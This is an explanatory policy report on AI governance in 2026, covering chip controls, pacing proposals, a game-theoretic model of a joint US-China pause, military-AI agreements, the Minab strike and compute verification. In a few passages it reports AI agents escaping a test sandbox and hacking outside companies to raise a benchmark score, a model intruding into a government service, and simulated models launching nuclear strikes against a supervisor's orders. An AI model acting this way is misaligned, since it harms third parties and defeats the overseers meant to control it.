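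Chip controls are a poor way to stop a hacker from running a published model, though a shortage of chips does restrict how many attacks a group can run at once. The November 2026 limit on remote access lets a data centre give covered companies up to 757 H100s, enough for 21 copies of Kimi K3. BIS could lower the limit, but a limit of 35 chips would affect many ordinary Chinese businesses and would do nothing about a criminal in France. Requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are would be more useful. The Commerce Department proposed this in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

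That leaves defence, which works whichever model the attacker uses. In 2019 the group behind QScan tried to break into NASA and failed because NASA had already patched the flaw. Patching quickly matters more now, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI helps them exploit it before everyone has installed the patch. Software that recognises known malware is becoming less reliable. The Russian group that used Claude had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it.

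Defenders can also use the strongest models before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic limited its release of Mythos in April 2026 for this reason. AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking ability, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos between August and November. AISI warned that this gap may not hold for a jump as large as Mythos, and the open model Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos in July.

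Early access has mostly gone to large organisations that run important systems and already have security teams. The networks that Kimi K3 can break into belong to smaller organisations. After the French attacks, China's Ministry of State Security advised using strong passwords, keeping industrial equipment off the open internet where possible and switching off unneeded remote access. That advice might have helped a supermarket with an exposed refrigerator controller more than early access would have.

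## Would stricter rules at home only help foreign rivals?

The US government can hold back a model made by Anthropic or OpenAI, but not one made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Opponents of stricter rules therefore argue that such rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones caught up.

### The race argument

President Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on September 21, 2026. He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). His former AI adviser, David Sacks, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China," so "every month counts," as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

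The argument is strongest if AI models become good enough to do most of the research on their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The country with the best models would then improve them fastest, so a lead of a few months could become too large to close. If China gained that lead because of an American rule, an authoritarian government would control the most powerful AI. And if Chinese developers were less careful about safety, the rule would have increased the danger that Congress wanted to reduce.

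Companies have also used the argument against rules that had little to do with any such danger. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Lobbyists later made much the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Some people who want to slow AI down also accept part of the argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

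### What the advocates of slowing down propose

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

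A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. It deals with competition from China by having governments work out together how to slow down before they have to decide whether to. OpenAI backed the letter but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

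In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law for American developers. It would require them to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, let independent testers examine the models, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using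 a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.

Dario Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes coordinating with Beijing on safety while keeping China short of chips so that the American lead lasts. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the three chip bills attached to the defence package.

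The chip controls and the slowdown conflict with each other. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Beijing would have little reason to join a slowdown if it expected the chip controls to stay and leave it permanently behind.

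Other critics objected to the domestic part. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who could shut down a model. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### How much speed would the rules cost?

How much a rule helps foreign rivals depends heavily on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan, as California requires, takes a few employees some time and does not hold up training. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated the American lead in computing power at one to two years and argued that the effect of safety rules was too small to matter by comparison. This argument is a good answer to objections against the three state laws, but a weaker defence of Amodei's plan, which is meant to slow companies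 down.

Anthropic has already slowed some of its own work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that the company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Six weeks is about a fifth of a lead of six or seven months, though the United States would lose that much of its lead only if OpenAI and Google waited too.

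A wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to each much stronger model. A company that produced two such models a year would spend four to six months doing research with its previous model. Its research would be set back by less than that, because its researchers would keep working and the older model would still be useful.

Some safety rules would help the United States keep its lead. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to protect the new model's weights from theft, and a stolen model would immediately give a rival months of progress.

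Slowing down can also prevent harm that has nothing to do with the race. OpenAI's agents attacked American companies, and more capable agents could do more damage at home whether or not China was six months behind. Trump treats losing the lead as the main threat, but if an accident is the larger threat, a bigger lead mostly means that the United States faces it before other countries do.

### Is the lead large enough to spend?

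Officials would need to know how much of a lead they could safely lose. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better, and under that assumption a slowdown would never be acceptable.

Qian thinks many of the other advantages people fear China has wouldn't matter in a slowdown lasting months. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it cannot turn the extra power into computing without more advanced chips. Its companies have recruited some prominent researchers from America, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

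The best Chinese models have been about six months behind the best American ones, but that gap may understate how much time the United States has, because Chinese developers get much of their progress by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding behind the leader, out of the wind. They can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), use methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy training data that costs far less a few months after it first goes on sale.

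The Institute for Progress estimated that the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that if American laboratories gave up some of their computing power, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. A rough calculation supports this. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and giving up half their computing power would shorten the American laboratories' lead by about that much.

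Holding finished models back for longer would do even less to help foreign rivals. Chinese laboratories could not copy a model until people outside the company could use it, while its American developer would keep using it internally.

If companies got better at preventing distillation, Chinese developers would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects people to find ways around them. The same defences should also widen the American lead, so a slowdown would begin with a larger lead, but that lead would shrink faster.

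### What happens when the leader stops?

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a mathematical model of a leading country and a follower. The model begins when AI can do all the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from the first point to the second. Computing power doubles every six months.

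Most of the important inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. These include a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader goes at full speed. They are assumptions for a scenario, and Gan does not present them as forecasts.

The follower begins six months behind and makes progress through its own research and by copying. Copying is faster when the leader is further ahead, because there is more to learn from it. Suppose the leader is six steps ahead and the follower takes one step a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it gets closer:

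| Steps behind | Own research per month | Copying per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Copying closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. The time to catch up is

ln(1 + 0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12 months

A follower that did no copying would continue at one step a month and catch up in six months. This simplified version holds the pace of the follower's own research constant. In Gan's full model, that research speeds up, and copying provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

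Gan calculated the 81% by taking the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and finding how much copying would make them consistent. It is therefore not evidence that Chinese developers copy that much. If the follower needed only eight months to catch up, the simplified formula would give a share of about 45%.

### When a rule at home makes things worse

In Gan's model, a country can cause a catastrophe by using a powerful AI or by training a stronger one. Safety research makes both less dangerous, but Gan assumes the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Most of the danger comes near the end, when the AIs are strongest.

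The table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world if the follower keeps racing.

| What the leader does | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If each country remains dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of its computing power to improve AI and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
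| Slows down whenever the monthly risk exceeds a cap | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

Under the first assumption, the last two rules raise the risk, although both make the leader's own AI safer. They delay the leader mainly near the end, which gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so two countries have very dangerous models at once. An early pause uses up the leader's lead while models are less dangerous, and the leader can do safety research during it.

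Doing research with older models is the rule closest to Amodei's 60 to 90 days, so this result is a reason to worry about his plan if China keeps racing. But the result depends on the first assumption, which is strong because the winner would need some way to stop the danger from the other country's AI, such as a defensive intervention. Under the second assumption, neither rule raises the risk, and a 12-month pause barely lowers it.

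Gan's model also gives some support to Amodei's wish to keep China behind. Halving the speed of copying would let the leader pause about three months longer, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would add about a month and a half.

### What if both countries pause?

If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 27%, assuming the first to finish ends the danger. That is only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone, but a joint pause can last longer because the follower does not catch up. The chance falls to 7% with a 24-month joint pause and to 2.3% with a 36-month one. If each country instead remained dangerous until it finished, a 24-month pause would still leave a 79% chance.

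Each country would also be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each possible outcome a value for the country making the choice:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Whatever the other country does, advancing gives the better result. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would have got 2.5 by pausing.

Monitoring can change this. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let *q* be the chance of getting caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

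3.2 − 2.2*q* = 2.5, so *q* ≈ 0.32

A 32% chance of detection is therefore enough to remove the incentive to cheat, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Many governments would want better odds than that. (How inspectors would actually look for cheating is a separate problem.)

The other country has to find the cheating before the follower catches up, and that gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power while they pause. After 24 months they have 16 times as much as at the start, so a follower that begins cheating then catches up much faster. Detecting it in time takes more monitoring, which costs more:

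| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0), so it will accept monitoring costs of up to 1.5. Monitoring costs reach that level at month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race.

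If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until at least month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would have to spend 1.72 on the first day and would never agree to pause.

### Which results depend on the assumptions?

Gan calculated the 18.9 months from risks chosen separately for the bargaining between the two countries, not from the 75% chance of catastrophe. Those risks are 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. With the scenario's own risks, a race from the start has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would then do better to stay paused than to join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would help. The threat becomes believable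 after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4.

If developing AI at full speed has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe, each country has less to gain from pausing, and cooperation at the original monitoring cost ends almost immediately.

The date when cooperation ends also depends on other assumptions. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. It lasts until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research and each can check that the other is doing it.

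A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and did not need to copy would be only 4.4 months from catching up when the pause began. The two would never reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost. By this reasoning, a joint pause would be easier to arrange while China is still short of chips.

The dates vary widely, but in every version the time to respond to cheating shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power. An agreement that also limited new chips would make it shrink more slowly. If the agreement stopped the growth in computing power altogether, a follower would need as long to catch up in month 24 as on the first day.

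## What have governments agreed so far, including on military AI?

A joint pause like the one in Gan's model would need a precise agreement between the United States and China, which have no treaty on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their meetings produced a dialogue on AI, a channel for warning each other about incidents and, according to one American official, a promise about military decisions. Other governments have signed several declarations and a convention. Most of these texts are not binding, and hardly any would help one government check whether another was complying.

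### The dialogue and the warning channel

In Beijing the two presidents agreed to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said the countries would set up a "protocol", partly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The plan did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 for anyone to download two months later.

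China and the United States held their first AI talks in the United States in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit, which followed, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. China calls the continuing talks an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue.

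The channel is the more practical of the two, but the governments have published almost nothing about how it works. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after a warning.

These gaps matter because AI incidents can look like attacks. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If it had got into a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and could reasonably have suspected the US government. A quick call from Washington might have calmed them, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion,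 told the US government, and found an official who thought it serious enough to pass on.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. A duty officer could recognise such an incident. An equivalent for AI might be an AI agent entering another government's network without permission, but neither government has publicly proposed this. Neither has promised to report any particular incident, so keeping quiet about one would not break the agreement.

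Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the Washington summit, the two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump made clear that he did not see any of this as a step towards slowing down AI, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI up to a country that was behind.

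The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as November 27. Bessent expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), though China's public summary did not mention testing. By December 5 neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting took place. It may have been held without an announcement or postponed. The Commerce Department's new limits on renting chips, issued three days before the Shenzhen summit, had given Beijing a reason to delay.

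### What did the leaders promise about military AI?

The day after the Shenzhen meeting of November 19, Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, which he considered one of the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

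The version that says "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. The other version covers only the start of a major operation, so a general could order an offensive and let software pick every target in it.

According to VOA, no written statement after the talks contained either version. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." He was speaking about AI in general, and about what the countries should do rather than what they had agreed. The presidents may well have said more in private, since Bessent had no obvious reason to invent this, but only the American side has reported it.

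An unwritten promise can bind a country. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to something its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat in conversation. The minister had made a note of his words, and Norway did not deny them. Lawyers would have much less evidence of any unwritten promise made at Shenzhen.

Neither government has defined "major" or "involved", and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither had explained how the understanding would work. The two armed forces already use such words differently. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China described the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Very few weapons fit that description. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human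 judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each strike. Both presidents could therefore have made the promise sincerely but meant different things by it.

The United States had also recently refused to put a similar limit in writing. Early in 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for such a use but insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. The dispute led to the court cases described earlier.

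Xi and President Biden made an earlier, clearer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written summaries. It covers only that kind of decision, which very few people in either country can make.

Some experiments support promises of this kind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Both studies used simulations and models that are now old, so they are better evidence that models can behave this way than of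 how often current models would.

A breach of the promise would be hard to detect. A missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a program chose its target, so the United States would probably learn of a Chinese breach only from a spy, a defector or an intercepted message.

### Would a human decision have saved the school in Minab?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing Pentagon investigators put the number of children killed at 123, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in all. People seem to have been involved throughout, so the case shows what a promise of human involvement can and cannot do.

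Most of what outsiders know comes from a Bloomberg report based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school in Minab stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. The school also had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

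The next step used AI. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, ranks possible targets and suggests weapons for them. It used Anthropic's Claude for part of this work, though it is not publicly known whether Claude helped select the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets.

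The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single officer approving all of them would have had under a minute and a half for each, and twenty officers sharing the work without a break would have had about 29 minutes per target. These are not the real times, since planners had surely reviewed many targets before the war, but they show how little checking a person can do at that pace without earlier review.

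Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools that look for inconsistencies in target data that people may have missed. Former military officials who spoke to Semafor in March blamed the people who had let the database go out of date, not AI. That is a fair account of the original mistake, but Maven helped the military act on its database much faster, and the staff who trusted it to catch errors checked less themselves.

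Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a person had verified the target at Minab. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision there, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By late November, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, which the United States denies, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

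If Cooper and Petraeus are right, the strike would have complied with either version of the Shenzhen promise. Keeping a person in the decision stops software from starting an attack by itself and makes someone answerable, in principle, for the order, but that person may not know what is at the coordinates. Connecting the analyst's system to the targeting database, or banning strikes on sites that had not been recently checked, would probably have done more to protect the children in Minab. Neither president is reported to have discussed such measures.

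### What other governments have signed

The table shows where the main multilateral efforts stood on December 5, 2026. REAIM is a series of summits on the responsible use of AI in the military.

| | Who has joined | What it asks | Does it bind? | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including the US but not China or Russia | Test military AI, train the people who use it, be able to switch it off | No | Each state decides what to publish |
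| REAIM declaration, Spain (February 2026) | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the US or China | Keep humans responsible, assess risks, share information | No | States share information if they choose |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to a 1980 convention, including the US, China and Russia | Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | The EU and more than a dozen states have signed, including the UK, Japan and the US | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI | Only those that ratify it | Each party reports to the others |
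| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | Nothing beyond taking part | No | There is nothing to breach |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet; Britain proposed it in November 2026 | Human control, disclosure, independent checks, public benefit | Probably not | Independent experts would check developers |

The Political Declaration, which the US State Department wrote, comes closest to addressing the problem at Minab. Its signatories say they will train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Bloomberg's sources described this bias at Central Command. The United States had therefore made a relevant promise three years before the strike, but nobody outside the Pentagon could check whether it was being kept. The first draft also included a commitment to keep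 humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the American government removed it before other countries signed.

Support for the declarations from the REAIM summits on military AI has shrunk as armies have found more uses for AI. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries signed a call to action, including the United States and China. About as many countries accepted a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China declined it. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

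China has since backed international rules on the military use of AI, and a role for the UN in making them, in a November 2026 joint statement with the Netherlands, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The two countries also promised to continue talks on export controls, so the Dutch had something to gain too.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

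Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Some of these weapons do not use AI, and most military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot decides when to fire (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Maven is not an autonomous weapon either. It recommends targets to people, so even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to Minab.

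Countries have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already limits mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The American delegation resisted a treaty in Geneva in the same week that Trump, by Bessent's account, agreed with Xi in Shenzhen on human involvement.

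The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly and limits on the rest, called it a missed opportunity.

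Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine ban and the 2008 cluster bomb ban outside the same convention, after talks under it had stalled or produced too little. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind many potential buyers but probably not the main producers.

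In the meantime, existing law still requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. For a strike like the one in Minab, that law is a better basis for complaint than anything governments have written about AI.

### Civilian agreements and the American refusal

The Council of Europe's convention is the first international treaty on AI that binds the countries that ratify it. It requires them to assess the risks that AI poses to human rights and to give people a way to complain. Governments can choose how to deal with private companies, and the convention exempts national defence altogether. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but the United States does not have to carry it out unless it ratifies it, which seems very unlikely under Trump.

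The UN's scientific panel also leaves out military AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the panel and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel's 40 experts report each year on what AI can do and what risks it poses. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the experts, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China, by contrast, wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

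The United States objects to international bodies having any authority over AI. Trump repeated his rejection of "globalist" regulation in the autumn, VOA reported, though in Shenzhen he added that "we have to watch it." His administration refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still joined more than 80 countries, including China, in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which consisted of general aims and voluntary projects. It seems willing to sign texts that require very little and to hold direct talks with Beijing, which it can end whenever it likes.

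Britain will test that position in 2027, when it leads the G20 group of large economies. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the group's leaders to agree at their summit a year later. Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

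Burnham based the proposal on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

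Independent checks are the most useful of the four aims, because nothing else governments have signed on AI would let outsiders examine a developer. The checks need people who can carry them out, and the American government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

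The G20 is a better place for such a compact than the Council of Europe because it includes the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus and its leaders' declarations are not binding. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Burnham could still get a compact by making it vague enough for Trump to accept, as India did in New Delhi. The independent checks would be the hardest part to keep. The first signs may come at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, since Britain's institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before then.

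## Could a binding international limit on AI be verified?

A binding limit on AI would need much stricter checks than the Manchester Compact does, because the United States and China would each want proof that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model. Inspectors could probably monitor large data centres that governments had declared, although some of the tools are years from being ready. Finding hidden data centres, or checking how an army uses a model it already has, would be much harder.

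### What would inspectors have to check?

Most proposed agreements limit the computing power used for training, because inspectors can count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals in July 2026 and divided verification into three tasks.

| What has to be true | Main tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres do only permitted work | Inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, rerunning declared training | Secure versions of some tools do not exist yet |
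| Every new AI chip goes to a declared data centre | Factory inspections, a chip registry, approval of each transfer | Governments have to open their factories to rivals |
| Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips | Satellites, electricity and sales records, informants, spies | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

The most direct check on a declared data centre is to rerun some of its training. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals and hands over a record of the work its chips did in between. Inspectors pick some of those stretches at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results. If 1% of the stretches are false, checking 300 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

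1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This would catch a false record but not an incomplete one. An operator could account truthfully for 900 of its chips and train a forbidden model on 100 that it left out, so inspectors also need to measure what all the chips are doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published how often relying on it would raise false alarms. Measuring the current that each chip draws may work better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current that an Nvidia H200 drew during different kinds of work, including training hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

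Inspectors could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a data centre. A device on the centre's external cable could compute a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that changes if any of the data does, and inspectors could later compare it with the operator's records. But neither government is likely to trust a processor that the other supplied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require a processor both sides trust.

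Another approach is to make cheating impractical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that chips training a large model exchange far more data than chips running one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a company serve its customers but not train a new model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, which is much easier to confirm.

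Tracking new chips looks easier, because so few factories can make them. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and follow it until it was installed in a declared data centre. Taiwan, the main producer, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China would have to let foreign inspectors into the factories that supply Huawei, and might reasonably suspect them of gathering information for the next round of American export controls.

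### How many chips could a country hide?

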